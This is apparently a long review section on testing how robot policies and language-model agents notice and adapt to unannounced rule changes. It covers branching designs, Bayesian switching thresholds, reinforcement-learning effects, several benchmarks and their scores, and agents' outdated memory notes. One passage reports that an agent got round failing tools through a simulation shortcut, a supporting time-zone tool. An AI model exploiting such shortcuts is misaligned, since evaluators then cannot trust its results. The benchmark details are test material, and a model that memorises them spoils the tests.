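To isolate the effect of timing, an evaluator has to make the same change at different moments in runs that are otherwise identical. The closest example comes from robotics. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, gave ten policies chains of five instructions for a simulated robot arm and changed something during one of them. Each case had three runs, identical until the affected instruction began. One had no change, one had the change in place from the start of that instruction, and in one the change arrived while the arm was moving. If *B*, *P* and *M* are the success rates in these runs, the loss from a mid-motion change splits into two parts:

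```
M − B  =  (P − B)  +  (M − P)
total     cost of       effect of
loss      the changed   when it
          world         arrives
```

For example, the policy X-VLA succeeded in 82.8% of cases without a change, 49.4% with the camera shifted from the start, and 63.8% with the camera shifting mid-motion. The new view alone lowered the success rate by about 33 points, and the drop was about 14 points smaller when the camera shifted mid-motion.

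The same pattern appeared more weakly across all ten policies. Changes to what the robot sees, such as a shifted camera, a noisy image or different lighting, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they came mid-motion. For physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, Pakdamansavoji found no detectable effect of timing (−0.6 points, 95% interval −2.2 to +0.9).

A policy that is already partway to its goal has less left to do with the altered view, which could explain the benefit. To check this, Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction but left the world changed. All ten policies then did worse than when they continued from mid-motion.

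This check also shows how much a difference in available steps can affect scores. The rewound runs had only the steps left from a limit of 360, typically 28 to 66 fewer than the runs with the change in place from the start. A policy called 3D Diffuser Actor scored 12.4 points lower in the rewound runs. When both kinds of run had the same number of steps, the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

Pakdamansavoji also tested three policies with camera noise that began at one of six moments within an instruction. Success fell by 6 to 15 points when the noise began with the instruction, by 4 to 10 points when it began just before the grasp, and by at most 3 points when it began after the gripper had touched the object. The tasks differed between moments, and a later start left fewer steps in which the noise could do harm, so these results don't show that late changes are easier to adapt to.

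These results apply only partly to language-model agents, because moving a block changes the environment's state rather than its rules, and none of the policies had spent the run learning a rule that then failed. The parcel test can still use the same design, which would compare an agent that has always worked with the new bays to one that first encounters them at parcel 21.

### A branching test for agents with tools

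*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies branching to language-model agents and adapts the card-sorting idea to tools. In the main version, the agent arranges meetings for a user over 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot. All fifteen tools accept the same inputs and are described as doing the same job, but only one group works at any time. The others return a failure message with no explanation. The agent is never told which group works or when that changes.

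One group, A, works for the first 15 turns, and a second, B, works for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye resumes the saved session in three branches. In one, A works again; in another, a third group, C, works for the first time; in the control, B keeps working. After turn 65, each of the two changed branches splits in the same way, into a return to an earlier group, a switch to another group or no change. That gives nine branches, three ending at turn 65 and six at turn 90. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times for each of four models in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness.

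The accuracy measure is based on shares of calls. Let *sₖ* be the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the period after change *k*. Set-shifting accuracy after *K* scheduled change points, counting those where a control branch keeps the old group, is the product of these shares:

```
Φ = s₁ × s₂ × ... × s_K
```

An agent that sends half its calls to B while B works, and then a quarter to C while C works, scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The product falls with each added period, even if the agent adapts equally well each time. With a constant share of 0.8, it is 0.64 after two periods and 0.51 after three. Ye therefore compares models only on the same branch and uses the share *sₖ* to judge a single change.

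Ye also counts completed turns. A turn is complete if the agent calls at least one working slot-finding tool, uses the supporting tools the task requires, and takes no forbidden action such as sending an email without permission. The table gives the share of calls to the working group, then the share of completed turns, in the 25 turns after turn 40:

| Model | No change (B) | Back to A | New group C |
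|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52%, 98% | 52%, 100% | 25%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86%, 94% | 53%, 75% | 40%, 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40%, 100% | 82%, 99% | 17%, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70%, 80% | 74%, 74% | 23%, 39% |

GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns with the new group, C, but sent it only a quarter of its calls because it kept making wasteful calls to the old groups, A and B. It used all three groups in about half of those turns. A turn with two calls to A, one to B and one to C counts as complete, even though only 25% of its calls go to C. GPT-5.5 left out C in 13% of turns, compared with 57% for Gemini.

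The control run helps separate the effect of a change from a model's usual behavior. GPT-5.5 sent only 52% of its calls to the working group even when nothing changed, so its usual mixing of groups explains much of why its share was only 25% after the change. Returning to group A did not visibly lower its share. DeepSeek's share fell from 86% in the control to 53% and 40% after the two changes.

Ye changed the rules at fixed steps, so not every agent had settled on group B before the change. In turns 36 to 40, DeepSeek sent at least 80% of its calls to B in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini did so in 10. When agents in those runs later left out group C, they nearly always went back to B, which fits the definition of perseveration. GPT-5.5 and MiMo each reached 80% in only two runs. MiMo's failures are therefore weak evidence about whether it can give up a learned choice, since it had rarely settled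 on one. Changing the rules only after an agent reached 80% would have solved this for MiMo, but it would also have excluded most runs by GPT-5.5, which was completing its tasks without ever settling on one group.

The tree also contains a partial test of timing, because group C starts working at turn 41 in one branch and at turn 66 in another. Ye concludes that a model's place in the sequence matters little, since the shares of calls stay similar. GPT-5.5's share was 25% with the earlier change and 21% with the later one. The percentage of completed turns changed more, falling from 87% to 69% for GPT-5.5, from 66% to 44% for DeepSeek and from 39% to 23% for Gemini, and rising from 60% to 68% for MiMo. Both windows last 25 turns, but agents in the later branch had also been through a return to group A, so the drops could come from the later moment, the longer context or the extra change.

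### What an instruction can fix

Ye also added an instruction to the agent's prompt. It told the agent to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and not to mix groups within a turn. Averaged over the nine branches, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
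| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5's gain probably overstates how much better it adapted. Accuracy drops whenever an agent mixes groups, and the instruction forbade mixing, so the model could raise its score just by stopping the extra calls. DeepSeek's improvement is better evidence of adaptation. On one branch that ended with group C, 9 of its 16 runs without the instruction sent at most a fifth of their calls to that group, and no run did so with the instruction. MiMo left out the new group more often with the instruction, in 44% of turns instead of 34%.

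A more informative error message helped much less. On one branch, Ye replaced the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with this message and 0.06 without it, and DeepSeek's score also barely changed, but the new message was used in only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs.

The tools' descriptions strongly affected how many groups an agent used. In two other settings, incident response and cloud storage, Ye described the groups either as complementary parts of one service or as competing providers. Agents used fewer groups per turn when the groups were described as competing in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In cloud storage, GPT-5.5 went from all five groups to about one. This usually raised accuracy, but Gemini settled on a group that didn't work, and its accuracy stayed near zero. The low scores with complementary groups are hard to count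 as failures, because Ye told the agent in the incident-response descriptions that it needed all the groups to see the whole picture.

Ye's paper is a single-author preprint, and all the tools are simulated. Judging by one published log, the simulation appears to have contained a shortcut. DeepSeek had used group A from the start and ignored both changes. When its slot-finding calls failed, it took a free time from a supporting tool meant for comparing time zones and used it to draft the invitation. The grader marked such turns as incomplete, but because the agent already had a time to propose, it had little reason to keep looking for a group that worked.

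Some checks support the main pattern. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo behaved similarly in a different harness, though with only four runs each. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye ran six times, also kept using the new group alongside the old ones and completed 99% of turns. When Ye changed which tools served as group C, GPT-5.5 still sent the fewest calls to the new group, so a preference for particular tool names doesn't explain the result.

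### Moment and notice together

No study of language-model agents appears to have varied only the timing of a rule change, or to have tested each timing both with and without telling the agent about the change. Pakdamansavoji's experiment with revised instructions comes close. The robot was told its new goal either at the start or mid-motion, and success was 9.4 points lower when it was told mid-motion, in a small exploratory sample. But the experiment changed the goal rather than the rules, and it always told the robot about the change.

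The harder parcel test, with four colours and four bays, could fill this gap. The agent sorts 34 parcels under the old rule, and the evaluator saves the session after parcels 20 and 34. From each save, the agent sorts 20 more parcels in each of three branches: a silent change, the same change with a message that the rules have just changed, and no change. One repetition takes 154 parcels. If the later change hurts performance only when it is silent, the longer history probably makes the change harder to notice. If it hurts performance equally with the message, the agent more likely struggles to work out the new rule or act on it.

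## Giving the agent enough evidence to notice

An agent that keeps following an old rule has made a mistake only if the evidence it has seen already favours switching. In the parcel test, the bays never make errors, so once an agent has learned the old rule, a single red parcel rejected by bay A proves that something has changed. If the bays sometimes rejected correctly sorted parcels, the same rejection could be bad luck, and bay A could still be the best choice for the next red parcel.

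*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations with reversal learning. Thirty-two people and three macaques played a version in which one option always gave a reward and the other never did, so a single missed reward proved that the options had swapped. People switched after 96% of missed rewards and the macaques after 71%. In a noisier version, the better option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Among rules that switch after a fixed number of misses in a row, switching after two earned the most. The 37 people who played this version chose the better option on 71.6% of trials, close to the two-miss rule's 73.9%. A player who always waits for a second miss would therefore look slow in the first version but nearly ideal in the second.

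### How many failures justify a switch

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle world in which they could calculate the best moment to switch approaches. In a typical puzzle, the agent has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the rules changed.

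Suppose the rule has changed in 5% of games. Out of 1,000 games, 50 are changed and 950 are normal. The key fails in all 50 changed games, but only in a fifth of the normal ones at each attempt:

| Failures of the key | Changed games left | Normal games left | Chance that the rule has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| 2 | 50 | 38 | 57% |
| 3 | 50 | 7.6 | 87% |

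In general, if *ν* is the chance of a change before any evidence and *k* is the number of failures, Bayes' rule gives the belief

```
π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)
```

A belief of 57% doesn't by itself settle which tool to use, because the key can fail even in a normal game. If the agent has one attempt left, its chances of success are

```
key:     (1 − π) × 0.8
hammer:  π
```

The key and the hammer are equally likely to work when π is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. After one failure, the key has a 63% chance of working and the hammer 21%, so the agent should try the key again. After two failures, the key has a 35% chance and the hammer 57%, so the agent should switch. If it has two attempts left after the first failure, the best plan is to try each tool once, and the order doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds.

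The answer depends on how likely a change was to begin with:

| Chance of a change beforehand | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 | Best to switch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% | 1 failure |
| 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% | 2 failures |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% | 3 failures |

The evaluator knows that the rule will change, but the agent usually doesn't know how often rules change. Without assuming a rate, nobody can say that an agent switched one failure too late. But each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five, so agents with different reasonable starting beliefs soon reach the same choice. Using the key after ten failures in a row would be justified only if the agent had initially thought a change less likely than one in ten million.

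In the chest puzzle, the change is in place before the first attempt, so the calculation needs a small adjustment for a rule that changes during a run. Suppose the bays in the parcel test reject 20% of correctly sorted parcels but never accept a wrongly sorted one, and that the rule has a 5% chance of changing before each parcel. An accepted parcel proves that the old rule still held, so the probability that the rule has changed starts again from 5% with the next parcel. One rejection raises it to 21%, a second in a row to 62% and a third to 90%. The later figures are slightly higher than for the chest because the rule has had more chances to change, but the agent should still switch after two rejections.

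Even in the original parcel test, an agent may not know that the bays are reliable. If it assumes a 5% chance that the rules have changed and a 5% chance that a bay rejects a parcel by mistake, it should be 51% confident of a change after one rejection and 95% confident after two. An evaluator who wants to treat one rejection as proof should therefore tell the agent that the bays never make mistakes. Otherwise, it is fairer to allow a second rejection before counting an error.

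### How training affects the decision to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used their puzzle world to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model more stubborn. They trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, each on nine million games produced by a scripted player. This player hedged by switching with probability π(*k*) after *k* failures. After two failures under the 5% rule, for instance, it took the hammer only 57% of the time, although the hammer was always the better choice.

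The models learned to hedge in the same way. The researchers then trained them further with GRPO, the method that Singh and colleagues used on terminal tasks, and rewarded them only for solving the puzzle. The table shows how much probability the models gave to switching, out of the total for the two tools:

| Situation | Ideal belief in a change | Before reinforcement learning | After it | Better choice |
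|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rule, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Stay |
| 5% rule, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Switch |
| 30% rule, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Switch |

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive in both directions. On new puzzles, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

The result was different when the models had rarely seen anyone switch in time. The researchers made timely switches rarer by having a second scripted player, who switched only after four failures, play most of the games. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch, but none of 90 did when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In these models, reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. They kept earning rewards for using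 the key, which usually worked, and couldn't earn any for switching if they never tried it.

Between these extremes, the agent usually learned to switch tools under either all nine test rules or none. Of 210 training runs, 138 ended with an agent that switched under none of the rules, 53 with one that switched under all nine, and only 19 with one in between. The successful agents seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool, since they switched even under rules where they had almost never tried it during training.

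A single count predicted fairly well which runs would succeed. Because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same puzzle, a group in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, teaches the model nothing. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that one attempt at puzzle *i* switches at the right moment and wins. The expected number of groups with at least one such win, with *N* attempts per group, is

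```
D = Σ (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N)
```

where the sum covers every group in the training run. About half of the runs learned to switch when *D* was 35, a tenth when it was 10, and nine-tenths when it was 80. The researchers can calculate *D* before training starts.

This also explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. With the most frequent switching, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second win in the same group adds little, so a few large groups provide fewer lessons than many small ones. More training helped for the same reason. At a level of rarity where no run had succeeded, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four to eight times as much training, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

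The figure of 35 applies only to this world and training recipe. A lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words and symbols, and each game was essentially a choice between two tools. The researchers tested only GRPO and close variants. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GRPO improved adaptation much more when training included changed tasks, but those results have other possible explanations.

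Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pre-training. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time and recorded which tool it chose after one failure. The final version switched tools 95% of the time when its prior link between obstacle and tool was weak and 74% when the link was strong. This suggests that familiar rules are harder to give up, but part of the difference existed before any failure. The model also won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so the researchers could not test whether their count predicts how it learns.

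### When the agent has to collect the evidence

In the chest puzzle, the agent gets evidence whenever it tries a tool. In AdaExploreBench, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, the agent must collect most of the evidence itself. In one scenario, the agent supervises production in a factory. Each case is a work order described by eight numbers, such as the remaining labour hours and the trend in the line's output. The agent can keep the current schedule, reorder the work, authorise overtime or move the order to another line.

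Only three of the eight numbers matter. A hidden rule turns them into a score *s* between −1 and 1, where a higher score calls for a stronger action. The rule may add the numbers up, depend on the weakest or the strongest of them, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies. Each action has a target score *c*, which is −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 from mildest to strongest, and its payoff depends on how close *s* is to that target:

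```
wₖ = exp(−8(s − cₖ)²) / Σⱼ exp(−8(s − cⱼ)²)
payoff of action k = (4wₖ − 1) / 3
```

If *s* is 0.25, for example, the payoff is 0.72 for overtime, −0.19 for the two neighbouring actions and −0.33 for keeping the schedule. Payoffs have no noise, so the same action on the same case always gives the same result until the rule changes.

An episode has twelve batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases, which Wang and colleagues call probes, and see the payoff each of the four actions would give. Probes are optional and don't affect the agent's total payoff. After the agent submits its choices for a batch, the benchmark removes that batch's cases and choices from the agent's context but leaves the payoffs and probes. The agent can therefore see when its payoffs fall, but it has to use probes to find out why.

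The rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7. In the factory, a rising output trend calls for a milder action before the change and a stronger one after it. The expected repair time of a machine also stops mattering, and a forecast of machine downtime starts to matter instead. The number of labour hours remaining matters in the same way throughout. In the main version, the change alters the best action in about half of the cases, so an agent that still follows the old rule will get many cases right.

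The change is unannounced, but the prompt warns that the rule "may or may not change". It also says that a much worse batch means either the agent's rule is wrong or the true rule has changed, and suggests more probing. The scores therefore measure how well agents adapt when they have reason to expect a change, and may overstate how well they would adapt without a warning.

The table gives calibrated accuracy, which is 0 for random choices and 100 for always choosing the best action, with partial credit for choices that are nearly as good. Each model played 256 episodes in the main version. The other columns show versions in which the rule never changed, the agent kept its full history, or the agent had to probe before every batch. Gemini did not play these three versions.

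| Model | Main version | No change | Full history | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

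Wang and colleagues report that, on average across six models, removing the change raised scores by 6.2 points and keeping the full history raised them by 9.4. Including Qwen3.5-9B changes these averages to 5.3 and 10.3. For most models, the lack of evidence lowered scores more than the change itself did. An agent may score low in the main version because it is bad at designing experiments, even if it adapts well to the evidence it has.

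Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse with its full history. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an old probe after the change. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on the accumulated evidence without checking whether that evidence still held.

### Why more probing didn't help

Stronger models generally probed more, which might suggest that weaker ones only need to try harder. The next table shows the number of different probes per episode in the main version, how many of them the agent repeated after the change, and how well it identified what had changed, on a scale from 0 to 100:

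| Model | Probes | Repeated after the change | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

Forced probing, a direct test of this idea, raised the average number of probes from about 43 to 63 across seven models, but their scores fell by 1.4 points on average, which could be chance. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and scored 2.8 points lower, while GPT-6 Sol made about a fifth more probes and scored 7.9 points lower.

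Wang and colleagues think the agents chose uninformative probes, although they did not measure probe quality directly. Repeating an earlier probe is the clearest way to detect a change. Because the payoffs have no noise, any difference in payoff proves that the rule has changed. Within each of the five most accurate models, episodes with more repeated probes tended to have better identification. But when GPT-6 Luna was forced to probe, it made 45 more probes per episode, and the number of repeats rose by less than two.

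Agents also drew the wrong conclusions from good probes. In a factory episode, GPT-6 Sol tested two cases after the change that differed only in the output trend. When the trend was rising instead of falling, the payoff for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12 and the payoff for reordering fell from 0.67 to 0.51. A rising trend now clearly favored a stronger action. But GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action for an order on a line with steeply falling output, and lost 0.33 when reordering would have earned 0.5. At the end of the episode, it correctly named the forecast as the new factor but still gave the old direction for the trend's effect.

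When a change altered which factors mattered, agents identified it 33.5% of the time, but they identified only 10.8% of reversals. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. In 36.3% of episodes, agents gave the same description of the rule before and after it changed.

A better understanding of the change didn't always improve an agent's choices either. With forced probing, Qwen3.8-27B's identification score rose from 25.9 to 38.7, but its accuracy rose by only one point.

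AdaExploreBench can't show how close these agents came to the best achievable result. A score of 100 means always choosing the best action, even on the first case after the change, before any learner could know the hidden rule. It would be more useful to compare the agent with a player that starts with the same information and uses it well.

### Calculating how long detection takes

Before building such a player, an evaluator can estimate whether the evidence is strong enough. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a classical limit on how quickly any method can detect a change. If the method raises a false alarm once every *γ* steps on average, its average delay is at least about

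```
ln(γ) / D
```

where *D* is the average amount of evidence per step after the change. The limit is accurate when false alarms are rare. If the old choice fails with probability *p₀* before the change and *p₁* after it, then

```
D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))
```

With one false alarm per 100 steps, this gives:

| Failure rate of the old choice, before and after | Evidence per step | Shortest average delay |
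|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | Unlimited | 1 step |
| 20% and 100% | 1.61 | About 3 steps |
| 25% and 75% | 0.55 | About 8 steps |
| 40% and 60% | 0.08 | About 57 steps |

A test of the last kind with only 20 steps after the change would penalise agents for missing something they could not reliably detect. Longer runs also require more evidence, because they give a method more chances to raise a false alarm. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that the shortest possible detection delay grows with the logarithm of the run's length if the risk of any false alarm stays the same.

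An agent doesn't always need this much certainty before it acts. In the noisy task that Sang and colleagues used, the failure rates were 25% and 75%, yet the best simple rule was to switch after two misses. A mistaken switch there lost the agent a few rewards and was easy to undo. If switching meant deleting files, it would make sense to wait longer.

### A fair player to compare with

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) shows how to build a player that has no access to hidden information. The agent runs an import business for 26 simulated weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and customer demand, change. A random seed fixes these changes in advance, so every player with the same seed faces the same events. Some signs are deliberately ambiguous. For example, in the first week of a canal closure, traffic drops exactly as it does in a false alarm, so even an ideal player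 can't tell them apart yet.

The reference player sees the same weekly figures as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that costs least on average. A second player orders enough to restore a fixed stock level each week and ignores all signs of trouble. Deb and Krishnan discarded scenarios where these two players' costs were nearly the same, since reading the signs brought little benefit there. They score an agent between the two:

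```
skill = (cost of ignoring the signs − agent's cost)
        / (cost of ignoring the signs − reference player's cost)
```

In one scenario, ignoring the signs cost $9,101, the reference player spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with ignoring the signs, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference player has an advantage because it knows the true probability of each event, while the agent gets only a description in words. Agents still beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs, but its results show that using the evidence well usually saved money. The four models tested named 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more overall than the player that ignored every sign. Like some agents in earlier tests, they noticed the problem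 but didn't respond well to it.

### Checking a test before agents take it

An evaluator can apply the same approach to a simple test in six steps, shown here for the parcel test in which bays wrongly reject 20% of correctly sorted parcels.

1. Write down what an agent that still follows the old rule would see under each rule. Only steps where the responses can differ provide evidence of the change. In the parcel test, every parcel does, but in AdaExploreBench the old and new rules often favour the same action.

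2. Estimate the shortest delay from the formula. Here it is about three parcels, well within the 20 that follow the change. If the delay were close to 20, the evaluator could reduce the noise or add more parcels.

3. Write a player that uses only the information the agent gets. For small tests, it can calculate the exact belief in a change. For larger ones, a script can use CuSum, an algorithm that adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that no method detects changes faster on average in the worst case, in the limit of very rare false alarms. With these bays, CuSum amounts to counting rejections in a row, because a single acceptance shows that the rule being followed still works.

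4. Compare this player with one that never switches, using the same random draws. A script that swaps the bays after two rejections in a row gets about 13.6 of the last 20 parcels accepted on average. A script that keeps the old rule gets none, and a player that knows the new rule from the start gets 16. The change is easy to detect in this test. If the first two scripts scored nearly the same, the test could not distinguish an agent that adapts from one that doesn't.

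5. Run the player in a no-change control with the same noise. The two-rejection script makes a mistaken swap about once every 30 parcels, which costs it roughly one acceptance in 20. Noise can hurt agents much more than this. In one version of the machine experiment by Alderete and colleagues, the rule never changed but the correct objects worked only 70% of the time. Accuracy was 73% to 77%, compared with 100% when they always worked.

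6. List what the player knows that the agent doesn't. This script's author knew that the bays make mistakes and that the only alternative rule is a swap. An agent that has to discover both will need more parcels, so the evaluator should either tell it these facts or allow extra time.

If the player recovers within the steps allowed, the evidence was sufficient for a player with the same knowledge. If a scripted player fails, the change may still be detectable, so the evaluator should try a better player before concluding that the test provides too little evidence.

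## Testing agents that keep notes from one task to the next

In most of the tests so far, an agent saw the old rule and the new one in the same session, so all the evidence was in its context. An agent that works for someone over weeks may start each task with an empty conversation and carry over only what it has saved. If the bays in the parcel test swap overnight, the agent starts the next day with no record of accepted parcels, only a note that red parcels go to bay A. It has to notice that the note is out of date, get the day's parcels accepted, and correct the note for next time.

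Outdated notes are hard to filter out. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on memory systems for agents, points out that such a note is still relevant to the task, so a search for relevant notes will keep finding it. Deleting it isn't always right either, because it may still be an accurate record of the past.

### A folder moves but the policy stays the same

Suppose an agent's notes contain the location of a delivery folder and the policy for deliveries. The folder then moves without notice, while the policy stays the same. The agent searches for the folder, finds it and completes the delivery. Afterwards, its notes could be in any of four states:

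| Folder in the notes | Policy in the notes | What happens at the next delivery |
|---|---|---|
| New location | Kept | The agent can deliver at once |
| Old location | Kept | It has to find the folder again |
| New location | Lost in the rewrite | It has to look up the policy again, or may break it |
| Old location | Lost in the rewrite | It has both problems |

The agent gets the same score for the first delivery in all four cases. This example comes from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, which presents ReScopeBench, a benchmark that scores the agent's notes as well as its work.

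One ReScopeBench run closely matches this case. The folder for one kind of delivery changed before task 7. GPT-5.5 used the old folder from its notes and received a delivery policy violation error, which was misleading because the policy had not changed. GPT-5.5 saved a warning that its entry was out of date. At task 9, it looked up both the folder and the policy, replaced the folder and kept the five other details in the entry. It then made the same delivery in five later tasks without looking anything up.

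### How rewriting damages good notes

Notes can get worse even when no rule changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise written lessons after each. With these lessons, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, so the repeated revision seems to have caused the drop.

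The researchers then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes in a longer series of puzzles:

| How the agent updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but did not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records of earlier puzzles | 76.6% |

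Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without notes. With notes, it peaked at 80% and had fallen to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Evaluators therefore also need a control run in which the rules don't change.

Keeping everything is less attractive once rules change, because the raw records include results under the old rule. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested memory systems on tasks where a saved fact changed and the agent needed the latest value. Systems that replaced the old value when a new one arrived were reliable across three models, but those that searched saved text by similarity of meaning sometimes failed badly, depending on the model and the random seed. Replacing one fact, such as a folder's location, may therefore be much safer than rewriting a page of general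 lessons.

### How ReScopeBench works

ReScopeBench contains 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including cinema booking, medical appointments and a file system. Each application has a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks that rely on the same hidden facts. ReScopeBench divides these facts into structural experience, such as where things are, and rule experience, such as which actions are valid under which conditions.

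The 26 changes happen between tasks, without notice. Eleven alter only rules, such as which kinds of appointment a group of patients may have. Others move or rename things, change who has permission to act, change which tools do a job, or replace resources such as cancelled trains. Each change makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong and leaves the rest valid. Twelve applications have one change, four have two, and two have three.

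Each of 20 models goes through every series twice, with the same starting state, tasks, tools and changes. In one run, the model keeps its notes and can search records of earlier tasks. In the other, the software erases the notes and records after each task. Comparing the runs shows the value of saved experience, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the changes, because they occur in both.

Each application has a budget, because an agent with unlimited time could look everything up again in every task and never need its notes. The researchers set the budget high enough for the agent to finish the tasks and correct outdated knowledge, but too low for it to search everything again. In one task, the agent had 17 units to correct four clinical forms. A lookup used five units and a correction used two, so the agent could make all four corrections with one lookup, but not with two.

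All four models whose runs the researchers describe had the necessary facts in their notes, and nothing had changed yet. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and corrected all four forms using eight units. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro checked one doubtful entry first and also corrected all four. GPT-5.4 made three lookups and had enough units left for only one correction.

### Measuring updates and recovery

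To score the notes, the researchers list the statements that a complete set of notes should contain at each point in the series. After a change, let *N* be the statements that the agent needs to add or correct. Update coverage is the share of *N* that its notes contain after the first affected task:

```
update coverage = 100 × (statements in N recorded correctly) / (all statements in N)
```

Recovery timeliness also counts what the agent should have kept. Let *V* be the related statements that were in its notes before the change and are still true. Let *L* be the number of tasks from the first affected one until the next change or the end of the series, and let *τ* be the first of these tasks after which the notes contain all of *N* and *V* at once. Then

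```
recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − τ + 1) / L
```

or zero if the notes are never complete. Suppose the folder moves before task 7 of 16, so *L* is 10. An agent that records the new folder in task 9 and still has the policy has *τ* = 3 and scores 80. If it lost the policy while correcting the folder, it scores nothing until it has restored the policy.

Recovery timeliness doesn't measure whether the notes stay complete. The researchers tracked 1,520 sets of statements for two more tasks after the agent first completed each set, and about 10% became incomplete again.

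The table shows eight of the 20 models. All columns run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Task score without saved experience | Task score with it | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 33.5 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 44.9 |
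| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
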